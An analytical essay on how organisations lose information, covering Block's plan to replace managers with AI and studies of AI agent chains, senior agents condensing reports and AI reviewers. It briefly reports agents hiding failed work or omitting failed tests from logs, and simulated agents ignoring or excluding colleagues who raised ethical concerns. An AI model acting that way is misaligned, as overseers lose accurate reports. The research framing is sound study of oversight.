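Block's employees have reasons to be careful about what they write. A message about a fault that once went to two teammates now reaches, in principle, the person who controls everyone's job. Dorsey said he expects decisions like the February cuts to become much easier, because more of the company will be legible. He was talking about how many people the company needs, but an employee could reasonably conclude that the records may one day help decide who stays. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (Observer, November 2026) mentioned a reported second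 round of layoffs that year.

Sussman and Sproull's participants distorted negative feedback less when they typed it, so workers might write blunter reports for software. But those participants were addressing another person and had no career at stake. A worker who isn't worried about upsetting a machine may still worry about what her boss will learn from it.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would give teams the same project with the same hidden fault and ask them to keep notes. One group would be told that only teammates would read the notes, another that a human manager would summarise them for the chief executive, and a third that an AI would do so. If both summarised groups mentioned the fault less often than the first, being reported on would be the problem. If only the AI group did, employees would be reacting to the software. Researchers could also count mentions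 of good news to see whether people were writing less about everything or only about failures.

If people do become guarded, the damage may be hard to see. Block's staff could keep a cheerful written record and discuss the real problems by phone, much as the Chinese statisticians kept their genuine figures to themselves. A middle manager might at least hear the gossip, but the system would have only the written record.

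Dorsey wants player-coaches eventually to be assigned as teachers to people who don't report to them, which might do more for candour than the AI does. An engineer could then admit a mistake to somebody who doesn't control her promotion. The plan doesn't cover how the coach would pass the news on, or whether the engineer would still confide in a coach who did.

### Payments as an honest signal

Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world". People may lie in surveys, but a payment records something that happened. Block's transaction data also doesn't pass through staff, so, like the market prices that Mao's government did without, it could reveal a failing product that everyone inside the company was praising.

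Payments are less informative about causes. A shop that takes fewer card payments may be losing customers or may have switched to a competitor's card reader. Many faults also don't affect payments until it is too late. A security hole, for example, has no effect on payments until somebody exploits it.

Customers can also change their behaviour once it has consequences. Block uses Cash App Score, which measures a customer's financial activity, to help decide who can borrow. Since September 2026, a partner has also offered the score to outside lenders. Someone who needs a loan now has a reason to move money through Cash App in ways that raise the score. The red flags on Punjab's dashboard gave inspectors a similar reason to adjust what they recorded.

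Even accurate payment data needs interpretation. CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026) reports that Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, cited strong repayment rates on Cash App loans as a sign that consumers were managing their finances. In the same quarter, losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables rose 65.6%, to $601.7 million, while consumer lending grew by 40%. Both accounts can be true, and a shift towards riskier loans could explain why losses grew faster than lending. But a system that reported only repayments would give the board a more favourable picture than one that reported only losses.

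### A relay with no career

In *AI Organizations Without Managers*, a post on a United Nations University blog, Lin (2026) goes further than the essay. Lin writes that managers slant information to protect themselves, and that Block's system is meant to relay it without the distortion, politics or career incentives. Lin offers no evidence that it does, but there is a serious case for the claim.

An AI relay has no salary, promotion or department budget to protect. If it uses many copies of one model, a copy can check a questionable summary against the full record, because no rival team is guarding that record. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, made a related argument in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms. Dorsey also wants everybody at Block to have the same access. An engineer could then ask the system about a fault she reported and see whether the answer mentions it, whereas few engineers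 see what their manager told the vice-president.

Block has built some of the tools for checking. PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) describes Buzz, a shared workspace Block released in July 2026, where AI agents join as members and the software logs every action under each agent's identity. An investigator could use such a log for the knowledge test by comparing what an agent had read with what it reported.

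Better records might reduce motivational loss even with the managers still in place. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) models a chain in which people at each level contract with those below. Delegation reduces the communication and information processing required of the person at the top but creates new incentive problems. Those problems disappear if each person's contribution is monitored well enough and the contracts are made in a particular sequence. If AI makes monitoring cheap, a company might get much of the benefit without removing a layer of managers. But the model is about contributions to joint production, and a firm can measure an employee's output precisely without learning about a fault she hasn't reported.

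Critics doubt that a system can hold everything a manager knows. In *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, carlotorniai gives the example of a factory technician who hears a bearing failing before any sensor detects it. Block is less exposed to this problem than a manufacturer because its products are software and transactions. Lin also accepts that hierarchy remains appropriate where software can't collect the information automatically.

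carlotorniai also asks who would notice if the system's priorities drifted, and how an employee could challenge its recommendations without a formal route for complaints. The question matters for motives because somebody has to set those priorities. Botha said that management would choose the objective, perhaps a mix of growth, gross profit per employee and customer satisfaction. If a system's instructions tell it to watch gross profit per employee, it may give little space to a warning that would require hiring more people. No part of the system needs to fear anyone for that to happen. Training for approval could have a similar effect, and researchers have also tested whether agents hide failed work.

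Using one model everywhere also removes a safeguard. Human managers have different prejudices, so one manager may pass on a warning that another dismisses. If each reader misses one warning in five, two readers who make independent mistakes would both miss a given warning one time in 25, but two copies that make the same mistakes would both miss it one time in five. Copies of a model may therefore provide much less of the redundancy that Downs wanted than the same number of independent readers would.

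One of Simon's reasons for candour also doesn't apply to an AI system, because it has no career. A manager who buries a warning risks her job if it comes out. If the system leaves out the same warning, there is no consequence unless its developers find the omission and change the model or its instructions. Whether it reports the warning therefore depends on how they trained and instructed it, and on whether anyone compares its reports with the records.

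## Chains of AI agents that pass on short notes

Like a company's records, the record of an agent's long task can become too long for a language model to read at once. The software around the agent then replaces the record with a summary, and the agent continues from that. Developers call this compaction. A handoff is similar, except that a different agent continues from the note.

*KVMem* (2026), a paper on running very long agent tasks on a consumer graphics card, explains that compaction has to lose something because the software chooses what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. If two different histories lead to the same summary, and a later question has a different answer in each, an agent with only the summary can't be right in both cases. The argument doesn't establish how much is lost or at which step.

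Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this with agents that had no evident reason to withhold anything. Only the next agent read each note, and it needed the information for the same task. Nobody rewarded or punished the writer for the note's contents. Any loss should therefore come from the channel.

### A world of dials and lamps

Liu built 56 small worlds, each a computer program with hidden rules. An agent reads a text screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the screen that results. A life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a fatal rule. Nobody tells the agent the goal. A row of five marks shows its progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches in that life.

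One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need by being off, dim, bright or blinking. Pressing the first button lights the first mark and starts a countdown of three moves. Before the countdown ends, the agent must set the dials to match the lamps and press the second button, with at least one other move between the two button presses. Otherwise the life ends. Four correct completions light all five marks.

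The screen shows none of these rules. A new agent turns a dial, presses a button and sees some lamps change, and then its life ends. It can't tell whether the dial, the button or the delay was to blame. If each dial has four settings, one for each state of a lamp, a random guess sets both dials correctly one time in 16, so the agent may never see a correct completion in its first life. With records of several lives, it could compare successful and failed attempts and notice that the dials matched the lamps only when the operation succeeded.

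Each world comes in 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and each life uses a different version from the last. A sequence of moves that solves one version solves another at most 5% of the time, so an agent can help its successor only by passing on a rule.

Liu also wrote a note for each world that states all its rules in 300 characters or fewer, about two long sentences. Liu's reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without this note and in 95.8% with it. So 300 characters are enough to state the rules, and a low score shows that the agent didn't know them, not that it played badly. However, Liu had to reword several notes that already contained every rule before the model could use them.

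### Eight lives for one agent, or one life each for eight

Liu compared two ways of playing eight lives. In one, a single agent played all eight in one conversation and kept everything it had seen and said. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each. Each agent received only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor, then wrote a new note based on the old one and what it had just seen.

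The table gives average scores out of 5. The averages for the chain and the lone agent cover only the fifth to eighth lives, when they had had time to learn. The share lost is the gap between the lone agent's score and the chain's, divided by the lone agent's gain over an agent with no information.

| Model | No information | Chain | Lone agent | Liu's own note | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
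| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

All six models lost between 19% and 48% of what they had gained from experience. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the lone agent had in its fourth life. For the other two, the eighth agent matched the score the lone agent had reached after two and a half to three lives. The chains learned more slowly than the lone agents but were still improving at the end.

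The chain's agents also finished less often. With gpt-6.1-sol, they reached the goal in 57% of the late lives, compared with 74% for the lone agent. The weaker models rarely reached it in either arrangement, so counting only finished tasks would have missed much of their loss.

### What each control isolates

The chain differs from the lone agent in three ways. A new agent takes over after each life, notes about the past are limited to 300 characters, and the writer of each note has seen only the previous note and one life. Liu added two chains to separate the effects of these differences. In the table, each arrangement differs from the one above it in only one way.

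| Arrangement | What the agent has when it plays | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | Everything it has seen and said | No note |
| Chain with the full record | The screens and actions of all earlier lives | No note |
| Chain with notes written from the record | A 300-character note | The screens and actions of all lives so far |
| Ordinary chain | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life |

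The gap between the lone agent and the chain with the full record measures the loss from changing the agent. The next gap measures the loss from shortening the record once, and the last measures the loss from summarising summaries. Liu ran all four arrangements on three models, using the ten worlds where each model had lost most. The table shows the marks lost with each change.

| Model | Changing the agent | Shortening once | Summarising summaries | Total loss |
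|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Liu detected no loss in performance from changing the agent. Agents that read the full record did about as well as the agent that had produced it, and with gpt-6-astra they did slightly better. One possible reason is that the record held only screens and actions, so a new agent did not inherit its predecessor's wrong guesses.

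For the two strongest models, gpt-6-astra and gpt-6.1-sol, most of the loss came from summarising summaries. When the writer could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 82% and 70% of the loss. For gpt-5.6-terra they recovered only 40%, and slightly more of the loss came from shortening the record once than from shortening it repeatedly. A weaker model may summarise poorly even when it can read the full record.

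The 82% figure is partly a result of using the lone agent as the baseline. Because gpt-6-astra's fresh agents beat the lone agent, the total loss is smaller than the two losses from compression added together. If we measure from the chain with the full record instead, summarising summaries accounts for 60% of the loss for gpt-6-astra, 69% for gpt-6.1-sol and 47% for gpt-5.6-terra.

Choosing the ten worst worlds may also exaggerate the effect, since some chains probably did badly there by chance. Liu checked the result for gpt-6.1-sol on all 56 worlds and still found an effect. Notes written from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%, though the uncertainty around the 0.39 is wide, from 0.15 to 0.64 marks.

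### Why the rule never reaches the note

Liu broke the rules of the 56 worlds into 323 facts and had a language model check which facts each note included correctly. Two language models doing this check agreed on 91% of the judgements. After the first life, gpt-6.1-sol's notes included correct versions of 30% of the facts. This share rose to 50% by the fifth life and then stopped rising.

In gpt-6.1-sol's notes, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. These two rates almost explain why the notes stopped improving. If half the facts are correct, each step loses 11% of that half and adds 14% of the missing half, so the total barely changes. Losses and gains balance when about 56% of the facts are correct, a little above what Liu found.

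The chain kept conclusions fairly well but was slow to reach new ones. On the ten worlds with the largest loss, only 16% of the text in gpt-6.1-sol's late notes stated true rules, while 65% recorded events from a single life and 18% made false claims. An agent that had seen one failed attempt with the dials could only write down what happened in it. Its successor had no other attempts to compare it with, because the earlier agents' observations had been lost.

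When the writer could read the full record, the share of facts stated correctly rose from 24% to 47% on the worlds that Liu graded for gpt-6.1-sol. The notes did not get longer.

This answers the knowledge test, because the writer usually didn't know the missing rule and so could not have been hiding it. The agents in the ordinary chain had together seen the evidence, but no single agent had seen enough of it. Something similar can happen to honest people in a hierarchy. If three engineers each see one harmless-looking fault and each leaves it out, their supervisor can't notice that the faults form a pattern.

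The closest thing to bad news in these worlds is a fact about what ends a life. Liu found that notes left out these facts no more often than other kinds, which also points to limited capacity rather than a motive to hide bad news.

This loss is worse than the uncertainty absorption that Simon and March described, where a reader who doubts a conclusion can at least ask for its grounds. In Liu's ordinary chain, the evidence disappears before anyone can draw a conclusion from it.

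### Longer notes, better instructions and stronger models

Liu tried several ways to improve the notes. The table shows gpt-6.1-sol's scores on its ten worst worlds. A dash means Liu reported no result for that combination.

| Request to the writer | 300 characters | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Revise the note you received | 1.98 | – | – | – |
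| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Mark what you verified and record what you can't explain | – | – | 3.49 | – |
| Ordinary request, with the full record to read | 3.47 | – | 3.47 | – |

Changing the instructions had little effect. Asking for a revision raised scores by 0.33 marks, which could be chance with only ten worlds. The list and the request to mark verified claims did slightly worse than the ordinary request at the same length. Both ask writers to be careful about evidence that they didn't have.

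Longer notes helped up to 1,500 characters, probably because they had room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain but a later agent could combine with its own. When the writer could read the full record, longer notes didn't help.

In the capacity test, letting the writer write a longer note recovered much of the information lost in the ordinary chain. Letting the writer read more recovered nearly as much without lengthening the note. A company that responded to poor reports only by allowing longer ones would get some of the benefit, but all its executives would have more to read.

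Many agents already summarise their earlier summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) prints a compaction prompt with instructions to combine earlier summaries with new messages and remove outdated detail, and with headings for decisions, rules, open tasks and exact identifiers. Such headings may protect facts an agent already knows, such as a file name, but Liu's results suggest they won't help much with a pattern that nobody has recognised.

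For programming agents, *You don't need long context* (2026) found that the most accurate summaries kept a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, the agent's current plan, and whatever it needed to finish. Liu found that instructions help little, but Liu's agents had to work out for themselves what they were supposed to do, whereas a programming agent has a written task to copy.

The same paper reports that ordinary summaries tend to overemphasise whatever the record repeats. In a company's records, a routine message that appears fifty times could crowd out a warning that appears once, even though the model gains nothing by leaving the warning out.

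Stronger models lost a smaller share overall, but they still had losses. Liu grouped the worlds by how quickly the lone agent first reached the goal. With gpt-6.1-sol, the loss was only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that the lone agent solved within two lives, 0.62 in the 20 that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or remained unsolved.

The loss is largest in worlds that a model can understand within eight lives but not after one. A model that understands a world after one life can put the rule in its first note, and one that still doesn't understand it after eight has little to pass on. The largest loss therefore moves to harder worlds as models improve. The two strongest models lost most in worlds where an agent had to infer what an indicator meant, as with the lamps. The weaker models learned little in those worlds even with a full memory, and lost more in others.

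A better model in a company's middle layer would therefore pass on simple findings more reliably, but it might still lose the hardest ones, such as faults that show only when somebody compares many small observations.

### Chains of people and chains of retellings

Liu adapted the design from an experiment with people. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives in each. After each game, they edited the message they had received about it and passed it to the next person in the chain.

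Each generation won about 1.5 more levels than the one before. In most games, the average chain and the average person playing alone with unlimited lives reached the same level after roughly the same number of lives. Liu's chains of models, by contrast, needed about twice as many lives as a lone agent.

These results don't show that people hand over knowledge better than models do. The human players had two lives, so they could test an idea before writing, and the next player started the same game from its first level. Liu's agents had one life each, and their successors faced a different version of the world. The messages in the human chains also grew from a median of two sentences to six, which is probably more than 300 characters. The lone players came from a separate study with different pay. Liu suggests letting people play the same worlds as the models, which would make the comparison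 fairer.

Tessler and colleagues also paid players a bonus that depended partly on how well the next player did. Participants therefore gained by being helpful, whereas many subordinates risk something by being candid. The experiment shows how well a human chain can pass on information when its members have an incentive to do so.

Players who did badly changed the message less, so good advice often survived a poor player, and performance could recover with the next one. Similarly, a manager who doesn't understand an engineer's report might do better to forward it unchanged than to rewrite it.

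Earlier experiments with language models tested a simpler task, in which the text contained all the content from the start. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models that are now old. The models had to rephrase each text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. Texts changed more when the instructions gave the models more freedom.

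Perez and colleagues did not count lost facts, but they found that rude and disrespectful language quickly fell to nearly zero, whatever the starting text. The texts also became more positive under the two looser instructions than under rephrasing. An engineer's angry complaint might therefore come out of such a chain as a polite remark, even though no agent had any reason to calm the reader. Training may explain this, since developers train models to avoid offensive language.

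A model's results after one step sometimes did not predict its results after many. In one task, the model Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. A company that compared summarisers on a single report might choose the wrong one for a chain.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeated translation between languages distorted texts. Tighter instructions and less random word choice reduced the distortion. Instructions can help in a translation chain because the writer has the full text and only needs to change it less. In Liu's ordinary chain, the evidence was missing from the note, so no instruction could restore it.

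### Adding more agents

Liu's agents worked one after another, but agents can also divide a task and work at the same time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with matched computing budgets across arrangements. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, a senior agent assigned the pieces and checked the results.

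Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. On average, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, centralised agents failed 53.7%, and independent agents failed 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate. The amplification figures did not reliably predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the arrangements.

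Their count of omissions bears more directly on information loss. They recorded how often agents failed to use facts they needed and had already established. The rate was 24.1% for independent agents, 8.3% for centralised ones and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. So a senior agent that compares reports can catch some omissions, but it can't recover an observation that no subordinate reported.

The centralised teams made fewer omissions but were not more successful on average. They took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent with the same total reasoning budget, so each turn had about a quarter as much. The result also depended on the task. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study different sources separately, but 50% worse at a crafting game in which each step depended on the one before. This fits Liu's finding that handoffs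 hurt performance when an agent needs what earlier agents learned, but the experiment can't separate the effect of lost information from that of the smaller reasoning budget per turn.

Rong He's *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) considers taller hierarchies. It assumes that an agent that receives b findings passes on each with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is at most 1 and δ measures how quickly findings crowd one another out. An agent that reads all N findings itself then passes on C × N^(1−δ) of them on average.

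Now suppose that k levels of agents share the reading. Each agent receives only b = N^(1/k) findings, but a finding reaches the top only if all k summaries include it. The number that reaches the top is N × (C × b^(−δ))^k, which equals C^k × N^(1−δ). Repeated summarizing exactly cancels the benefit of giving each agent fewer findings, so each added level multiplies the number that reaches the top by C.

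Rong He estimates C at 0.571. After an allowance for misunderstood instructions, each added level keeps about 54% of what would otherwise arrive, so a hierarchy with two added levels would keep 29%. Barndt's human subordinates passed on a larger share of the important items. But the estimate of C comes from a single agent searching the web, and it counts a search result as lost if the agent's next message doesn't mention it, even if the result was useless. The derivation is more convincing than the estimate, because it needs only the assumption that crowding follows this formula and the fact that a summary can't contain more findings than its writer received.

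Levels can still protect the top agent from errors. If each item it reads has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that it reads no errors is 13% with 100 items and 82% with ten summaries. This assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than one finding, which seems to favor tall hierarchies.

There is little evidence from practice. Of the 7,244 coding-agent sessions that Rong He examined, only 7.8% involved delegation to another agent, and none had more than one level of delegation.

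### How far the remedy extends

Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's working memory and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Organisations could do the same. If whoever wrote the minutes of NASA's 24 January meeting had worked from the engineers' charts instead of McCormack's spoken summary, they would at least have seen the figure of 640.

If Block's software rereads the original messages each time it updates its picture of the company, it resembles Liu's chain with notes written from the record, but if it adds new messages to the previous day's picture, it resembles the ordinary chain.

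But a company's records are much longer than those of eight lives in a toy world, and no model can reread all of them for every summary. Even a record short enough for a model to read in full may be too long for it to use well. In Rong He's data on research agents, doubling the number of sources an agent had already found reduced its chance of ever using a given new one by about 21%. Somebody would still have to choose which part of the record the writer reads before anyone knows what will matter.

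Liu, the experiment's only author, has not released the code, so other researchers can't yet rerun it. All six models come from two developers, and Liu tested the chain with the full record on only three of them, using ten worlds for each. Liu does not claim that the loss would be the same size in software engineering or other real work. The worlds have clear rules and a fixed goal, while a company's staff may disagree about what the problem is.

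Liu's agents also wrote their notes for a successor instead of a superior. They had no bad result of their own to explain and no reader whose approval affected them. The program saved every screen and action, so the record was complete. By contrast, an employee who leaves a fault out of her notes, or an agent that leaves a failed test out of its log, keeps it out of the record that the next writer would consult.

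## Senior AI agents that condense their subordinates' reports

In Liu's chains, the evidence had disappeared by the time a later agent needed it. A senior agent that condenses its subordinates' reports is often in a better position because it can open the reports themselves. It can still fail to use what they contain, in which case the information is lost after it reaches the senior agent.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, built a benchmark, RI-Bench, to test how senior agents handle their subordinates' material. They prepared the material in advance, changed one property of it while keeping the rest of the case the same, and examined the senior agent's output. They would have learned little from checking whether the agent reached the right decision, since a chair can reach the same decision by weighing arguments or by counting votes.

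### A judge, a committee chair and a conference

In the court setting, an agent acted as judge in 120 real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted one false fact in one side's argument, usually about the lower court's decision. The agent could also open the case record, which was correct.

In the parliamentary setting, an agent chairs a British select committee and writes its inquiry report from witnesses' written evidence. The researchers took one important claim from each of two opposing witnesses and rewrote each claim to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a single region. They then checked whether the limitations appeared in the report.

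The third setting is peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Four reviewers assess a paper, an area chair summarises their reviews and recommends a decision, and a program chair decides. The researchers took 118 papers with known outcomes and had a language model write new reviews. Some were specific, citing details of the paper, and others were generic enough to fit almost any paper. In the test of the chairs, three generic reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one specific review argued for it. Both chairs could read the full paper.

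Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 episodes. In some episodes the agent received only its role and task, and in others it also received a list of duties, such as judging reviews by their evidence instead of counting votes.

| What the senior agent did | Role and task only | With a list of duties | Range across models, role and task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge repeated the false fact | 3% of rulings | 3% | 0–7% |
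| Committee chair dropped both limitations | 47% of cited claims | 33% | 20–65% |
| Program chair followed the generic majority | 48% of decisions | 28% | 20–71% |

The judges repeated the false fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. The real figure may be lower, because human readers confirmed only 5 of the 15 such rulings in a sample. The agents may have remembered some of these famous cases from training, so the result doesn't prove that they checked the record.

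Without the list of duties, 86% of rulings gave the correct fact but never mentioned that a lawyer had got it wrong. Only 9% pointed out the mistake, compared with 25% when the duties were listed. Someone who reads a ruling that omits the mistake doesn't learn that one of the sources was unreliable. Similarly, if a senior agent in a company silently corrected a subordinate's figures, the director would get a true report but wouldn't learn that the subordinate makes mistakes.

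The committee chairs often left claims out. Without the duties, they cited 877 of 1,920 claims and kept at least one limitation for 467 of those, so about 24% of all claims reached the report with a limitation attached. With the duties, about 37% did. A chair may have good reasons to omit a claim, and omitting it misleads the reader less than citing it without its limitations. The percentages depend heavily on who reads the reports. In a sample, three human annotators put the share of cited claims that had lost both limitations at between 14% and 85%, so the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how often chairs drop limitations.

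### When following the majority is a mistake

The 48% figure for the program chairs overstates the effect of the generic reviews, because agents that saw only the paper already disagreed with the conference 31% of the time. The generic reviews therefore added about 17 percentage points, with no increase for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. With the list of duties, the agents followed the generic majority slightly less often than their reading of the paper alone would predict. But they also agreed less often with majorities whose reviews were specific and supported the real decision (91% of the time instead of 99%), so the duties may have made them more contrarian as well as more careful.

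The agents did respond to review quality. When two specific reviews faced two generic ones, they sided with the specific pair more often than the paper alone would explain, whichever way that pair argued. But enough generic reviewers could outweigh a specific one. In a test with 30 papers and four models, 28% of decisions followed the generic side when it outnumbered the specific reviewer by two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one. Removing the numerical scores barely changed the results, so the agents were responding to what the reviews argued.

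Some deference to the majority is reasonable. If each reviewer is independently right 70% of the time, a three-to-one split favours the majority by odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, based on the votes alone. Two machine-learning specialists who examined four of the papers found the lone dissenter's points accurate more often than those of one of the majority reviewers, but they mostly judged the majority's side better grounded overall. Xie and colleagues accept that they haven't shown the dissenter to be right.

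The odds depend on the reviewers being independent. If the subordinates are copies of one model, a senior agent that treats their matching reports as separate evidence counts a shared error several times.

### Neither fear nor lack of room

Lack of space doesn't explain much of the loss, since the instructions set no length limit for the committee's report and a phrase such as "in a survey of 40 farms" takes up almost no room. Limited attention might explain much of it. The agents typically opened every file they had, but an agent can open a long file without using every line. The researchers didn't vary how much material the agents had to read. Court agents had fewer files than committee chairs and failed less often, but their task was also different.

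The direction test shows no general preference for good news. Without the duties, the program chairs followed hostile majorities on accepted papers 50% of the time and friendly majorities on rejected papers 46% of the time. Limitations disappeared about equally often whether the witness agreed or disagreed with the position on file for the inquiry. But individual models leaned in opposite directions. Across both sets of instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna followed 72% of the hostile majorities and 15% of the friendly ones, while GLM-5.3-Flash followed 16% of the hostile majorities and 50% of the friendly ones. An organisation that uses one model would get that model's leaning rather than the average.

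Agents in other AI hierarchies do seem to discard unwelcome messages. In a post about simulated AI organisations, the AI developer Anthropic describes consultancy tasks in which some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. A single agent doing the whole task almost always took the ethical problems into account. The senders had reported their concerns, so more candour from them would not have helped. The cause may be narrow job descriptions more than dislike of bad news, because agents with specific roles concentrated on finishing their own part.

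Misunderstanding explains some of the loss in RI-Bench, because stating the duties reduced it. Among claims that the chairs cited under both sets of instructions, the share that lost both limitations fell from 46% to 33%. That third lost both even though the instructions told the agents to distinguish uncertain findings from established ones.

### A learned habit

A senior agent might also drop caveats out of a habit it learned in training. People often leave caveats out of summaries because their readers want the main point, and a model trained on such text might do the same. The habit would not depend on a wish to please or a shortage of space, so removing every reward or allowing longer reports would not change it. This would be a third kind of cause, alongside motive and bandwidth.

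The best evidence for it comes from tasks where the model had almost nothing to condense. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences. When a radiology report said that lung disease possibly explained an unusual gap on a chest X-ray, one model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. For scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of paraphrases changed how certain the claim sounded, and most models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as less certain. Differences in length didn't fully explain this.

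This is uncertainty absorption, though the task did not require it. Unlike the supervisor in the valve example, the models had room to include the doubt and were told to preserve the meaning.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase, so another layer of paraphrasing would have added little distortion.

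Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found something similar in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, which compared 4,900 research summaries by ten models, now mostly superseded, with the original texts. One trial found that particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called it an "effective and safe treatment option". For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained such a broad claim were nearly five times higher for models than for expert human writers. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of such a claim.

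Belem and colleagues had more success with a precise instruction not to change the certainty of the original. Errors toward more and less certainty then roughly balanced, but about 40% of the outputs still changed the certainty. A reader of hundreds of such reports would no longer get too rosy a picture on average, but couldn't trust any particular sentence much more than before.

Because models learn to overstate findings in training, the habit should vary between models trained differently, and it does. The Claude models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested did not make significantly broader claims than the original texts, so a model can shorten a text without overstating it. Claude Opus 5 also dropped the fewest limitations in RI-Bench. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst models at rewriting findings as news in Belem and colleagues' experiment, so good results from one model do not guarantee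 good results from others by the same developer.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already believe, and found no meaningful link. Models may instead copy the conventions of the texts they first learned from, or later training may have favoured confident answers because human judges preferred them. The second explanation would make the strengthening a motivational loss.

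Comparing the same model before and after training for approval would help separate the two causes. If the early version already drops limitations from witness statements at the same rate, ratings can't be the cause. The early version hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it would need worked examples to do the task. Those examples would have to keep some limitations and drop others, so that they don't teach the model to keep or drop them.

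Researchers could also add a phrase that strengthens a claim, such as "two later surveys agreed", and is as long as the limitation. An agent that is only being brief should drop both equally often, so brevity isn't the reason if it keeps the supporting phrase and drops the limitation. Researchers could then vary the kind of text and the reader separately. The agent's changes should depend on the kind of text if it is copying a convention, and on who the reader is if it tends to spare the reader. Claude Haiku 4.5 did change certainty more often in news (74.8%) than in paraphrase (48.1%), which fits a copied convention.

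Finally, researchers could ask the agent, after it has written its report, which limits the witness placed on the claim. A correct answer would show that the agent had taken in those limits, which the list of files it opened can't show.

### A second AI reviewer

If a senior agent drops something, another agent above it might restore it. In RI-Bench's peer-review setting, the program chair could read everything the area chair had read. Without a list of duties, it agreed with the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 decisions. With a list that told it to override recommendations that merely tallied votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939, and one small model accounted for 28 of the 48 disagreements. The second layer added time and expense and changed about 1% of decisions without the list and 5% with it. Both chairs appear to have run on the same model in each episode, so shared judgement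 may partly explain their agreement. A program chair from another developer would better test whether layers can correct each other.

A reviewer that intervenes can make things worse. Ali (2026), *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, gave a reviewing agent another agent's choice among seven options. The correct option was the one that did the most for everyone among those that met a condition protecting one party. When the reviewer's recommendation automatically replaced the choice, each of two small models changed 85 of 96 correct choices to incorrect ones. The form always requested a recommendation, which may have encouraged changes, although the reviewer could have repeated the original choice.

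Ali then let a reviewer change a choice only if it showed, in a record that a program could check, that the choice broke the protective condition and that the replacement met it. All 96 correct choices survived. But the rule also blocks improvements to choices that meet the condition but could be better, and these were common in a second set of tasks, about funding public projects. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, did better under the rule only if more than 46% of the choices that met the condition were already the best available. For the other, Mistral-Small-24B, the threshold was 68%. So whether to restrict a reviewer depends on how good the work it reviews already is.

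Giving the reviewer an explicit option to keep the original choice had opposite effects on the two models. Qwen3-8B kept all 48 correct choices, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the condition. Mistral-Small-24B replaced all 48 correct choices. The models are small and the tasks artificial, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger systems.

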